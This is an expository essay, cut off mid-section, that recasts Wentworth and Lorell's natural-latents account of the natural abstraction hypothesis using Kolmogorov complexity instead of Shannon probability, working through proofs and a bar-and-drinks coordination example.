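# Natural abstraction without probabilities: Kolmogorov complexity as a replacement for Shannon information

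## Natural abstraction, probability and Kolmogorov complexity

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that different minds learning about the same world will end up with much the same concepts, because the world itself determines which summaries of it are good. Most of the mathematics behind it comes from John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. His mathematics uses Claude Shannon's 1948 information theory, in which every quantity is an average over a probability distribution. Kolmogorov complexity measures information without a distribution, as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces a given string. Replacing Shannon information with Kolmogorov complexity is attractive because a deterministic world has only one history, and it is not obvious what probabilities would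 refer to in such a world.

### The hypothesis

Wentworth described the natural abstraction hypothesis in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 episode of Daniel Filan's AI research podcast AXRP. The hypothesis is that many kinds of agent shaped by evolution, training or some other selection pressure will converge on roughly the same abstractions. It also holds that humans mostly use these abstractions, and that they consist mostly of the information about one chunk of the world that still matters far away from it. For example, a water bottle contains roughly a mole of particles (about 6 × 10²³), but six numbers give its position and orientation, and a few more describe the lid. Noise wipes out nearly everything else about the particles before it can affect anything across the room.

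Part of the evidence is how fast children learn words. A baby can learn the word "apple" from one or two examples. There are far too many possible rules for sorting one-megabyte images into apples and non-apples for a child to find the right one by elimination, so the baby must already have a short list of things that a word might name. Wentworth has also argued that science could not work the way it does unless low-dimensional summaries were common.

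Concepts do change, though, and Filan gave the example of whales, which people once counted as fish. Wentworth answered that words point to clusters of similar things, that these clusters have blurry edges, and that a whale sits near the edge of both the fish and mammal clusters. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives this history more weight. It argues that independent groups of people do form matching concepts, but that inquiry keeps redrawing the boundaries, so concepts are not simply out there with fixed edges.

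*Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner's review of the research programme, distinguishes between the conjecture that minds converge and a particular mathematical description of what they converge on, namely information that many parts of the world carry redundantly. A failure of the probabilistic mathematics would therefore not refute the conjecture, and someone who accepts the conjecture can look for other mathematics.

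### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives the most developed version of the probabilistic account. It describes two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same observable variables, X₁ and X₂. These could represent two regions of space, or one region at two times. Each model also contains a latent, a variable that the agent does not observe but uses to explain the observable ones. Alice's latent Λ is a natural latent if it satisfies two conditions.

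Mediation means that X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). Λ therefore accounts for whatever the two parts have in common. For example, if X₁ and X₂ are batches of rolls of a die with an unknown bias, the bias is a mediator.

Λ is redundant if X₁ and X₂ each determine it on their own. In the approximate version, the remaining uncertainty, the entropy H(Λ | Xᵢ), must be at most some small ε for each part. For example, the colour of a bicycle in a photograph is redundant if any small patch of the bicycle is enough to determine it.

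The temperature of a gas in equilibrium comes close to satisfying both. Any sizeable chunk of the gas yields nearly the same temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed states of well-separated chunks are almost unrelated.

The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant latent. Suppose Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and a latent Λ′ can be read off from either one alone. Then X₁ and X₂ share the information in Λ′. All shared information passes through Λ, so Λ must determine Λ′. A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator and the largest redundant latent, and any two natural latents over the same parts carry the same information.

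Wentworth and Lorell use this to derive a result about translation. Suppose Bob's latent can be any variable that, like Alice's, mediates between X₁ and X₂. Then Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is natural. The "if" direction is the theorem just given. For the "only if" direction, Bob could have picked X₁ or X₂, since each is itself a mediator. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

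The result tolerates error, as an example in the paper shows. Carol has a coin of unknown bias, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. She tosses it 1,000 times and notes the median (in effect, which face came up more often), then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. Given the second batch, an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty remains about the median of the first, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. The theorem guarantees that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

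The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob assign the same distribution P(X₁, X₂) to the observables and agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂. They may differ about everything else, including their latents and any further observables. This is a modest requirement for two scientists who have watched the same experiments for years, but the theorem does not explain where the shared distribution comes from.

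### Probability in a world with one history

Filan pressed this point in the 2022 interview. He believes that physics is deterministic, and he holds the many-worlds view of quantum mechanics, on which distinct states always evolve into distinct states. He asked why anything in the world would have to involve probabilities if the world could have gone only one way.

Wentworth began with the example of billiards, where each collision roughly doubles any error in the angle of a ball, so a tiny uncertainty at the start soon becomes complete uncertainty about where the balls are. Filan asked why there should be any uncertainty at the start. Wentworth answered that instruments are limited. A person with a ruler and a good eye can place a ball to a fraction of a millimetre, but a nanometre will matter after a few collisions. Many states of the table produce the same reading, though each leads to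 a different future.

Filan was not satisfied, because the observer is also part of the physical world. In a chaotic system, the later position of every ball depends very sensitively on the initial state, so the balls' positions are in effect very precise measurements of that state. Filan asked why the person at the table isn't measuring it just as precisely. Wentworth replied that chaos makes things depend on very particular combinations of details, not on everything. Suppose a system's state is a long binary number. The first ten bits at the second step depend on the first eleven at the first step, and the first ten at the third step depend on the first twelve. After a hundred steps, the first ten bits depend on roughly a hundred of the original bits, which is more than ten bits can store.

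He also argued that a human body contains far fewer atoms than the rest of the universe, so the states of its atoms cannot encode both themselves and everything else, "unless there's some extremely simple structure in all the rest of the universe". Filan wondered whether the low-entropy beginning of the universe might be such a structure, but Wentworth did not think so.

Filan asked what it means, in a deterministic world, to call the mutual information between a person and the balls small. Wentworth proposed having the person guess the positions, having someone else measure them to the nanometre, and computing the mutual information from how well the guesses match the measurements, provided the guesses are coherent enough to imply probabilities. This works, but it takes the probabilities from the guesser, so someone with a better ruler would get a different number for the same table.

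These replies explain well why a person at a billiard table should reason with probabilities, but they do not produce a distribution that is a property of the table itself. Wentworth's side has a reasonable response, which his later status report, *The Plan* (2025), spells out for a gas. Any real observer, even a superintelligence, has some uncertainty about the molecules, and chaos amplifies it until only the conserved quantities (energy, number of particles and volume) are useful for prediction. Observers with very different instruments therefore end up with the same summary, and it hardly matters whose probabilities one started with.

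That seems right for gases, but it helps less with abstractions that don't depend on chaos. Wentworth conceded to Filan that the probabilistic framework handles mathematical abstractions such as groups and fields very badly, though they seem as natural as any others. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, an essay on the same research, defends the framework by arguing that selection pressure pushes effective agents toward something like Bayesian reasoning. That may well be true, but it doesn't address Filan's question, which was about the world rather than the minds of agents.

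### Shannon information when only one outcome is possible

The trouble is easy to see in the formulas. The entropy of a random variable X is

H(X) = Σ p(x) log 1/p(x),

where the sum runs over all outcomes x and logarithms are to base 2. If one outcome has probability 1, it contributes 1 · log 1 = 0, and the impossible outcomes contribute nothing. As Grünwald and Vitányi (2010), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, point out, this is also the only case in which entropy is zero. Mutual information is I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y). When the pair (X,Y) could have come out only one way, all three terms vanish and the mutual information is 0 + 0 − 0.

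If the world has only one possible history, a novel and its French translation had to contain exactly the text they do. Under a probability distribution that reflects this, they share no Shannon information, even though having the novel would make the translation much easier to reconstruct. Andrei Kolmogorov used this example in the 1960s. He wrote that the probabilistic definition suits a stream of congratulatory telegrams, but that it is unclear how to apply it to a novel, or to a translation in relation to its original.

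Natural latents have the same problem. If the shared distribution puts all its weight on the actual history, every variable that an agent could compute from the observables is a constant. It has no entropy, so it satisfies both mediation and redundancy. The temperature of the gas, the exact position of one molecule and the number 5 are then all natural latents, and they are formally equivalent. The definition remains consistent, but it no longer singles out any of these variables.

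### Kolmogorov complexity

Ray Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived in the 1960s at a measure of the information in a single object. Fix a universal computer, the reference machine. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes this machine output x and halt. Programs have to be self-delimiting: the machine can tell where a program ends without a separate end marker, so no complete program is the beginning of another. When the machine can also read a second string y, a shorter program may be enough to produce x, and the minimum length in that case is the conditional complexity K(x|y). K(x,y) is the complexity of the two strings as a pair, and the algorithmic mutual information of x and y is

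I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y),

the number of bits that one saves by describing the strings together.

K is tiny for the first million binary digits of π and almost certainly close to a million for a record of a million fair coin tosses, although both look patternless. A short fixed program can calculate π to any length. Its only input is the number of digits, which takes at most about log n + 2 log log n bits for n digits, or about 29 bits for a million. The coin record almost certainly has no such program, because there are too few short programs. At most a fraction 2^(m−n) of the strings of length n have complexity m or less, so only about one string in a million can be shortened by 20 bits or more. Shannon entropy is zero for both the digits and the tosses if the distribution allows only what actually happened.

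Mutual information also gives sensible values. Two copies of the coin record share nearly a million bits, because the second takes almost no extra bits to describe once the first is given. Records of two separate coins almost certainly share almost no bits. Two copies of the digits of π share only the few bits needed to specify them. Kolmogorov's illustration was a map, which gives a good deal of information about a region of the earth, although the fine structure of the ink and paper is unrelated to the fine structure of the ground. This is close to Wentworth's idea of an abstraction, and it involves no probabilities.

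K depends on the reference machine, but only to a limited extent. A LISP machine can run any Python program with a Python interpreter written in LISP, so a string's complexity in LISP exceeds its complexity in Python by at most the length of that interpreter. The same holds with the languages swapped. By the invariance theorem, the complexities that any two suitable reference machines assign to a string differ by at most a constant, which is the same for every string. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, remarks that this constant may be large but becomes irrelevant for strings that are long enough. For short strings, it can exceed the differences in complexity one wants to measure.

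K is also uncomputable, although it can be approximated from above. We can run all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and record the shortest one found so far that outputs x. Its length eventually equals K(x), but there is no general way to tell when it has, because a shorter program that is still running might yet halt with output x. No other method can compute K either. If a program could compute K, another program could use it to search the strings in order and print the first one with complexity above some number B. This second program needs only a fixed number of bits, plus about 2 log B bits to specify B. For large B that total is less than B, so a program shorter than B bits would print a string whose complexity is greater than B, which is a contradiction.

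The coding theorem links program length to a kind of probability. Feed the reference machine a program whose bits come from tosses of a fair coin. A particular program of length l turns up with probability 2^(−l). Add this up over all the programs that output x, and the result is m(x), the universal semimeasure. ("Semi" because some programs never halt, which leaves the total over all strings below 1.) Then

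K(x) = −log m(x) + O(1),

where O(1) stands for an error no larger than some constant that does not depend on x. The shortest program alone already contributes 2^(−K(x)). What the theorem adds is that all the longer programs together can raise this by no more than a constant factor: a string with a great many long programs must also have a short one. One may suspect that m is simply a prior distribution in disguise, an objection that goes together with the choice of reference machine.

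Finally there is the chain rule,

K(x,y) = K(x) + K(y|x), up to logarithmic slack.

One direction is obvious, because a program for x followed by a program that turns x into y makes a program for the pair. The other direction is that no joint description can be much shorter, which Bédard proves by counting. Let m be the complexity of the pair, and suppose there are about 2^l strings y′ for which the pair (x,y′) has a program of at most m bits. Given x, about l bits are enough to identify y among these strings. There are only about 2^m programs of at most m bits, so at most about 2^(m−l) strings can have as many partners as x has, and about m − l bits are enough to identify x among them. The two lengths add up to m, apart from the few bits needed to write down m and l.

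Those few bits are the logarithmic slack. Replacing K(y|x) with K(y|x*), where x* is the shortest program for x, reduces the slack to a constant error, because x* contains slightly more information than x. The length of x* is K(x), which no program can compute from x in general and which takes about log K(x) bits to state. For a string of a million bits, the slack is some tens of bits, which is usually harmless but matters when the shared information is only a few dozen bits.

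### From entropy to complexity and back

Each of Shannon's quantities now has a counterpart for individual strings.

| Shannon | Kolmogorov | Precision for strings |
|---|---|---|
| Random variable X with a distribution | String x | |
| Entropy H(X) | K(x) | constant, for a change of machine |
| Conditional entropy H(X\|Y) | K(x\|y) | constant, for a change of machine |
| H(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y\|X) | K(x,y) = K(x) + K(y\|x) | logarithmic |
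| I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y) | I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y) | constant, for a change of machine |
| X and Y are independent: I(X;Y) = 0 | I(x:y) is about 0 | logarithmic |
| X determines Y: H(Y\|X) = 0 | K(y\|x) is about 0 | logarithmic |
| Processing Y with a function g cannot raise I(X;Y) | Processing y with g raises I(x:y) by at most K(g) | constant |

The correspondence is also quantitative. Let f be a computable probability distribution, and let K(f) be the length of the shortest program that computes it. Grünwald and Vitányi show that the average complexity of strings drawn from f is at least the entropy H and exceeds it by at most K(f) plus a constant. For a simple source, such as a coin with a bias of one third, K(f) is small, so the average complexity and the entropy are nearly equal. A similar bound holds for mutual information.

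The bound is loose in just the case that troubled Filan. Suppose f puts probability 1 on a single long string with no short description. The entropy of f is zero, but its average complexity is the complexity of that string, which may be very large. This is consistent with the bound because a program for f becomes a program for the string with a small addition, which runs through the candidates until it finds one with probability 1. K(f) is therefore about as large as the discrepancy. Grünwald and Vitányi also show that when the program gets f as an input, average complexity and entropy agree up to a constant for every distribution. One could say that Shannon's theory counts only the information that remains once the distribution is known. In a deterministic world, the true distribution specifies the entire history, so no information remains.

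Many of Shannon's theorems carry over as well. Kolmogorov noticed in 1968 that complexity and entropy have similar properties, and Shen, Romashchenko and colleagues (2002) made this exact for one large class of statements in *Inequalities for Shannon entropy and Kolmogorov complexity*. Every linear inequality that is valid for the entropies of random variables is also valid for the complexities of strings, up to logarithmic slack, and the converse holds too. For instance, the information that two variables share given a third is never negative. For strings this becomes

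K(x,z) + K(y,z) ≥ K(x,y,z) + K(z) − O(log n),

where n is the length of the longest string. The version for strings is the more demanding one, since it has to hold for each particular triple, with no averaging to smooth out the exceptions.

The theorem of Wentworth and Lorell that a mediator determines a redundant latent belongs to this class. In terms of entropy it amounts to

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁) + H(Λ′|X₂),

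which is linear once the conditional terms are written out, and so it has a counterpart for individual strings. Other people have started to build theories of concepts directly on strings. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* treats a record of experience as one string and candidate concepts as further strings that have to fit together with it reversibly. A way of carving up the record is natural there to the extent that the parts do not duplicate each other and add nothing that the record did not already contain.

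However, the result on inequalities applies only to strings that are already given. It does not cover statements of the form "for all strings such as these there exists another string such that...", and mathematicians have found one such statement on which entropy and complexity differ. Whether two strings have a natural latent is a question about the existence of another string, so the result does not settle it.

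## Two observers sorting drinks: natural latents for individual strings

Wentworth and Lorell extended natural latents to individual strings in *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* (2024). They prove that if two observers have each found a natural latent in the same strings, a short program can turn either latent into the other. The theorem does not use a probability distribution, and it leaves open whether the strings have a natural latent.

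### The customer and the bartender

In a bar in a foreign country, a customer points at an unfamiliar drink on someone's table and asks for one. The bartender points to a picture on the menu to check, the customer agrees, and the expected drink arrives. The customer and bartender are both Solomonoff inductors, idealised reasoners that consider every program that would reproduce their observations and favour the shorter ones. They have settled on a category after pointing at one example each, far too few to identify it by elimination. Wentworth and Lorell treat this as a coordination problem of the kind Thomas Schelling studied, in which people have to make matching choices without being able to discuss them.

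If the bartender sorts drinks by alcohol content and the customer sorts them by colour, the customer may point at a blue drink and get a pink one of the same strength. The usual theory of short programs doesn't help much here, because it compares programs only by their length. Two equally short programs could both output a full description of everything in the bar and still have quite different internal structures, and any categories would be part of that internal structure.

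### Two conditions on short programs

Suppose first that the bar serves only vodka. The strings x₁, …, xₙ each record one shot, and both observers have all the strings. An observer describes shot i using a latent Λ, which is the same for every shot, and a remainder φᵢ, which holds details specific to that shot, such as a fingerprint on the glass. The reference machine must output xᵢ when it receives Λ and φᵢ.

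Λ satisfies mediation if there are remainders φ₁, …, φₙ such that the machine outputs xᵢ from Λ and φᵢ for all i, and the total length

len(Λ) + len(φ₁) + … + len(φₙ)

is within ε bits of the smallest total that any latent and remainders could achieve.

Λ satisfies redundancy if each xᵢ has a remainder φ′ᵢ such that the machine outputs xᵢ from Λ and φ′ᵢ, and len(Λ) + len(φ′ᵢ) is within ε′ bits of the smallest total length possible for a latent and remainder chosen for xᵢ alone.

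The words "for all i" apply differently in the two definitions. In mediation, one description must reproduce every shot, and it includes Λ only once. In redundancy, each of the n shots has its own description, which includes Λ in full and must be about as short as the best description of that shot alone, whether that uses another latent or none. Mediation therefore penalises a latent that omits something the shots have in common, because several remainders must then repeat it, while redundancy penalises a latent that contains anything a particular shot does not need.

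Each condition is easy to satisfy alone. For mediation, Λ can be a compressed record of all the shots, with the number i as the remainder. For redundancy, Λ can be empty.

### Eight shots from one recipe

Suppose eight shots share a 10,000-bit recipe that no program can shorten. The recipe is whatever the shots have in common, including the shape of the glass. Each shot also has its own 5,000 bits of noise, and no part of the recipe or the noise helps to shorten any other part. One shot then has a complexity of about 15,000 bits. All eight together have about 10,000 + 8 × 5,000 = 50,000 bits, since a joint description needs the recipe only once.

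For each of six possible latents, the table gives the length in bits of the best description that uses it. These lengths exclude the few bits needed for numbering and instructions.

| Latent | All eight shots together (minimum 50,000) | Worst single shot (minimum 15,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 120,000 | 15,000 |
| Half of the recipe | 85,000 | 15,000 |
| The recipe | 50,000 | 15,000 |
| The recipe and the noise of shot 1 | 50,000 | 20,000 |
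| A compressed record of all eight shots | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| The recipe and 1,000 unrelated bits | 51,000 | 16,000 |

Only the recipe reaches both minimums. Any two shots have 15,000 + 15,000 − 20,000 = 10,000 bits of mutual information, which is the length of the recipe. The recipe written backwards would work equally well, but a very short program converts one version into the other.

The last row differs slightly from the probabilistic definition. Under that definition, Alice could add the result of a private coin toss to her latent, and X₁ and X₂ would still be independent given it. For strings, unrelated bits make the description longer and so count against mediation. A string that mediates must therefore be nearly computable from the combined shots.

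### The theorem and its proof

Suppose Λ satisfies mediation to within ε bits, and another string Λ′ satisfies redundancy to within ε′ bits, for the same strings and the same machine. Then

K(Λ′|Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x)),

where x stands for all the strings together. In other words, a short program computes Λ′ from Λ.

To see why, suppose Λ′ contains k bits that Λ lacks. Each shot contains the information in Λ′, so each shot's remainder must include those k bits. Moving them into the latent would remove at least one copy and save at least k bits. But Λ is already within ε bits of the shortest possible description, so k cannot be much larger than ε.

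*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* proves the theorem with graphs whose nodes are strings, following the proof for random variables in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, a post from the same month. The chain rule gives a shorter proof, which resembles the algebraic one in *stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*. That note suggests the string version for readers who find it philosophically suspect to impose a joint distribution on latents as well as data, a worry similar to Filan's.

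The shorter proof goes as follows, with logarithmic slack left out until the end. One way to describe all the strings is to put the shortest program for the whole collection into the latent and let the remainders be the numbers 1 to n. This takes K(x) bits plus about n log n bits for the numbering, an overhead that does not grow with the complexity of the strings. The smallest possible total is therefore about K(x), and mediation gives

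len(Λ) + Σ len(φᵢ) ≤ K(x) + ε.

K(xᵢ|Λ) is at most len(φᵢ), because φᵢ is enough to get from Λ to xᵢ. Also, K(x) is at most len(Λ) + K(x|Λ), because one way to describe the strings is to start with Λ. Putting both into the inequality and cancelling len(Λ) leaves

Σ K(xᵢ|Λ) ≤ K(x|Λ) + ε.

So for someone who already has Λ, describing the strings together saves at most ε bits over describing them one at a time. If that holds for all the strings, it holds for any two of them:

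K(x₁|Λ) + K(x₂|Λ) ≤ K(x₁,x₂|Λ) + ε.

This is the counterpart for strings of independence given Λ.

Turning to redundancy, let p be the program for xᵢ that consists of Λ′ and φ′ᵢ. It is within ε′ bits of the shortest. Since p produces xᵢ unaided, the pair (xᵢ, p) has a complexity of at most K(xᵢ) + ε′. By the chain rule, its complexity is also K(xᵢ) + K(p|xᵢ). Hence K(p|xᵢ) ≤ ε′, and because Λ′ is part of p,

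K(Λ′|xᵢ) ≤ ε′.

A string nearly determines its own shortest program p, even though a program's output usually reveals little about how the program was written. This is because, by the coding theorem, a string has very few programs of nearly minimal length. Anyone who has the string and knows the length of p therefore needs only a few more bits to identify p.

Now let k = K(Λ′|Λ), the number of bits in Λ′ that Λ does not supply. Given Λ, we can describe xᵢ and then Λ′ in at most K(xᵢ|Λ) + ε′ bits. In the opposite order, by the chain rule, the same two strings take k + K(xᵢ|Λ,Λ′) bits. Comparing these for x₁ and for x₂, and adding the results, gives

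K(x₁|Λ) + K(x₂|Λ) ≥ 2k + K(x₁|Λ,Λ′) + K(x₂|Λ,Λ′) − 2ε′.

A joint description of x₁ and x₂ needs Λ′ only once, so

K(x₁,x₂|Λ) ≤ k + K(x₁|Λ,Λ′) + K(x₂|Λ,Λ′).

Subtracting shows that separate descriptions of x₁ and x₂ are longer than a joint one by at least k − 2ε′ bits. Mediation limits this difference to at most ε bits. Therefore k ≤ ε + 2ε′, plus the logarithmic slack from each use of the chain rule.

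The slack hardly matters for the vodka. The logarithm of 50,000 is about 16, so even twenty times that would be only 3% of the recipe. The slack matters more for short summaries of very large objects. A complete record of the particles in a water bottle might take 10²⁴ bits, the logarithm of which is about 80. The six numbers for the bottle's position and orientation, at 20 bits each, take 120 bits. If the slack is even twice the logarithm, every 120-bit string is computable from every other to within the slack, so the theorem is trivial for the bottle's position. Grünwald and Vitányi note that the logarithmic terms are unavoidable in this form of the chain rule. The theorem is therefore most useful for concepts that contain a lot of information, but the simplest examples of natural abstractions tend to contain very little.

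### The smallest mediator and the largest redundant string

The consequences are the same as for random variables. If Λ satisfies both conditions, a short program can turn any string that satisfies mediation into Λ, and a short program can turn Λ into any string that satisfies redundancy. In the table, half of the recipe satisfies redundancy, the recipe with the noise of shot 1 satisfies mediation, and the recipe lies between them. If Λ′ also satisfies both conditions, a short program can compute each of Λ and Λ′ from the other.

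This is enough for a bar that serves only one drink. The customer has a latent Λ and the bartender has Λ′. To pour a new shot, the bartender in effect runs the machine on Λ′ and fresh noise. Because a short program turns Λ into Λ′, the customer can describe the new shot using Λ and about 5,000 more bits, as with the earlier shots. Λ would barely help describe an unrelated object, such as a giraffe.

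The observers agree on part of the description itself, as well as its length. Both separate recipe from noise in nearly the same place, so they also agree on what another example would be like. However, the theorem does not show how either observer could find this separation. There is no general way to check that a description is close to the shortest, and a short program that turns Λ into Λ′ may take a very long time to run.

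### Whether such latents exist

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, wrote a favourable review of the post. The result made Kosoy more inclined to think that natural latents are useful for the foundations of agent theory, and less inclined to suspect that they come from relying too heavily on Bayesian networks (graphs that show which random variables depend directly on which). Kosoy most wanted the post to include a rigorous example, or a proof that natural latents of this kind exist.

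Kosoy suggested choosing a program Λ of high complexity that halts on every input, choosing long random strings φ₁, …, φₙ, and letting xᵢ be the output of Λ on φᵢ. With high probability, Λ should then be a natural latent over the outputs, though Kosoy was not certain of this.

The construction also requires that one can nearly recover Λ from any single output. Suppose Λ contains a table of a million random bits, uses the first 20 bits of its input to choose an entry, and outputs the input followed by that entry. This Λ is complex and always halts, but each output reveals only one bit of the table. The shortest description of an output leaves out the rest of the table, so Λ fails redundancy by about a million bits. It also fails mediation unless there are an enormous number of outputs.

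With that condition, we can easily prove that natural latents exist, using the vodka as an example. There are fewer than 2^50,000 programs shorter than 50,000 bits, so at least one 50,000-bit string has no shorter program. We can cut such a string into a 10,000-bit recipe and eight 5,000-bit pieces of noise. If the recipe and one piece of noise together had a description much shorter than 15,000 bits, we could use it to shorten the whole string, which is impossible. The figures in the table are therefore correct up to logarithmic slack. This proves existence only for some artificial strings. It is much harder to say whether strings that record real drinks have natural latents, and Wentworth and Lorell say there is no guarantee.

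Kosoy also saw a likely connection with sophistication, a measure of how much of a string's shortest description is structure and not noise.

### Fewer strings, same latent

A footnote to the post adds that a latent that is natural over some strings is also natural over any two or more of them. A commenter doubted this because a natural latent is supposed to contain exactly what the strings have in common, and a smaller group will often have more in common than a large one. Redundancy still holds for the smaller group, because it concerns one string at a time, but mediation seems to fail. The reply was that most sets of strings have no natural latent, and that where one exists, anything that some of the strings share must be present in all of them.

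The chain rule settles the matter in favour of the footnote. Let S be the smaller group, and suppose we have a shortest description of the strings in S. Any one of these strings yields Λ at a cost of at most ε′ bits, by redundancy. With Λ in hand, each string outside S costs only its remainder φᵢ. All the strings together therefore satisfy

K(x) ≤ K(S) + ε′ + Σ len(φᵢ),

where the sum runs over the strings outside S. By mediation, len(Λ) plus all the remainders is at most K(x) + ε. Combining the two inequalities and cancelling the remainders outside S, we find that len(Λ) plus the remainders inside S is at most K(S) + ε + ε′, up to logarithmic slack. So Λ satisfies mediation over S as well, with a slightly larger error.

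The commenter was right that mediation among all the shots does not by itself imply mediation among a subset of them. For example, the recipe together with the noise of shot 1 mediates among all eight shots, but describing shots 2 and 3 through it takes 25,000 bits, while their shortest description takes 20,000. The redundancy condition rules out latents like this one.

The footnote is true, but it shows how demanding the definition is. Suppose the bartender puts the same slice of lemon in shots 1 and 2, so that 2,000 bits of their noise are identical. Together, the eight shots now have a complexity of 48,000 bits. With the recipe as the latent, the total is 50,000 bits, so mediation fails by 2,000 bits. If we add the lemon to the latent, mediation holds, but the other six shots don't contain the lemon, so redundancy fails by 2,000 bits. Most everyday categories have subcategories like this,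 such as smoky whiskies among whiskies. These categories can have natural latents only if the tolerance is large enough to ignore what distinguishes the subcategories.

### Several kinds of drink

With only one drink, the observers have nothing to sort. The full version of the problem has eight drinks, which the observers try to divide into groups. Each group must have a non-empty natural latent, and the groups must be independent, meaning that a joint description of all the drinks is about as long as the separate descriptions of the groups combined.

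In Wentworth and Lorell's example, drinks 1, 2, 5 and 7 share one latent, drinks 3 and 4 share another, and drinks 6 and 8 share a third. If each recipe is 10,000 bits and each drink has 5,000 bits of noise, as before, the groups have complexities of 30,000, 20,000 and 20,000 bits. All eight drinks together have a complexity of 70,000 bits, the sum of the three, so the groups are independent.

If such a division exists, there is only one. Two drinks share information only if they are in the same group, and then they share at least the group's latent. Of the 28 pairs in the example, 8 share 10,000 bits and the other 20 share almost none. An observer can draw a line between any two drinks that share information, and the clusters of connected drinks are the groups. The customer and the bartender therefore find the same groups, and by the theorem they find nearly the same latent for each. When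 the customer points at drink 7, the bartender makes another drink from the latent for drinks 1, 2, 5 and 7.

The method can tolerate a few mistakes because the theorem's proof needs only two strings. If the bartender accidentally leaves drink 7 out of its group, drinks 1, 2 and 5 are still enough to make the latents match. The method fails if a group contains only one drink, because any part of a shortest program for that drink can serve as the latent, with the rest as the remainder, and the two observers may divide the program differently. The customer could point at a single drink successfully only because the bar contained others of the same kind.

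The observers may also find no division at all. Drinks 1 and 2 might share one thing and drinks 2 and 3 something else, or three drinks might be independent in pairs but not all together. A more ordinary problem arises when all the drinks have something in common. Suppose the bar serves everything in the same glass, which takes 1,000 bits to describe. Every pair of drinks then shares at least 1,000 bits, so the lines connect all eight into a single group. This group has no natural latent. If the latent is only the glass, describing all the drinks takes 121,000 bits instead of 71,000, because the description repeats the recipes. If the latent is the glass and all three recipes, it is 20,000 bits longer than any single drink needs.

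Small overlaps cause a similar problem, because an observer has to decide how many bits two drinks must share to count as connected. Lowering the threshold may merge separate groups. The post proves that latents within a group tolerate small errors, but it doesn't establish how far the division into groups tolerates them.

### Background knowledge

Wentworth and Lorell address the problem of the glass by treating the glass as known. If both observers have a description of the glass in a database that the machine can read, they can measure every complexity given that database. The glass then adds nothing to the complexity of any drink, and the three groups reappear. Wentworth and Lorell consider background knowledge the main reason to expect such simple structures in a complicated world. Kosoy thought this claim needed further justification.

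What counts as natural depends on what the observers already know. Suppose that, in the example of the eight shots of vodka, only the customer knows the recipe beforehand. Given the recipe, each shot has a complexity of 5,000 bits and all eight together have 40,000, so the shots have no information in common. The customer's natural latent is therefore empty, while the bartender's is 10,000 bits long. The theorem does not apply because the two observers measure complexity relative to different databases.

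Wentworth and Lorell avoid this by having each observer rely only on things the other can be expected to know. Their best guess is that natural latents also organise most background knowledge, which would help the observers agree on what to include. This is plausible for people who grew up among similar objects, but the first latents anyone learns cannot depend on earlier ones. They would have to be natural either with no background knowledge or with only what the observers share from the start, and the post gives no example of either.

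### What else the observers share

Wentworth and Lorell require Alice and Bob to share a distribution, but the customer and the bartender do not need one. Their latents summarise strings that record what is actually in the bar, so the result makes sense in a world with only one history. But they use the same reference machine. If their machines differed, ε and ε′ would include the number of bits needed to simulate one machine on the other.

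They also need to agree that a good category is one with a short description. Kosoy objected that real categories depend partly on what people value, because some features matter more than others for their decisions. To a customer with a nut allergy, a drop of almond syrup may be the most important fact about a drink, but it could add so few bits that it falls within the slack. Kosoy wondered whether rate-distortion theory might help. It deals with how short a description can be when some errors are worse than others. How bad each error is would then depend on the observer's aims, so observers with different aims might well end up with different categories.

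The most important assumption is that both observers have already divided the bar into the same drinks and seen all of them. Wentworth and Lorell call it their "most egregious simplification." Suppose the customer records each glass as a string, while the bartender records each table as a string. The bar has three kinds of drink, A, B and C. One table has an A and a B, another has a B and a C, and the last has a C and an A. The customer finds three groups of two glasses, each with its own recipe. For the bartender, every pair of tables has one recipe in common, so the tables are all connected. But no recipe is on all three tables, so they have no natural latent and the bartender finds no categories.

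Only the glasses have natural latents, which may itself be a reason to record them. An observer could try many ways of dividing up the bar and keep the one that gives the best categories. This seems promising, but for two observers to agree, they would also have to arrive at the same division, and the theorem compares latents only after the strings are fixed.

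## A point on a line and a parity check: shared information without a shared summary

Strings can share information without having a natural latent. In the bar example, every record contained the shared recipe, but shared information is not always a distinct piece of each string. A line and a point on it can share a thousand bits of information, even though nobody could extract the same thousand bits from each. When a parity check links three strings, any two of them determine the third, even though no two share any information.

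### A line and a point on it

Sometimes the shared information is easy to find. Let x be the first 2,000 bits of an incompressible 3,000-bit string, and let y be the last 2,000. Their mutual information is 2,000 + 2,000 − 3,000 = 1,000 bits, the length of their overlap. The overlap is a natural latent, since both strings contain it and the rest of x is unrelated to the rest of y.

*On common information* (Muchnik, 1998) attributes to A. A. Muchnik the question of whether any two strings have a third that is about as long as their mutual information and easy to compute from each. Péter Gács and János Körner had already shown that the answer is no in "Common information is far less than mutual information" (*Problems of Control and Information Theory*, 1973). Their argument was probabilistic. Muchnik gave a simpler one for individual strings, and the easiest version to follow uses geometry.

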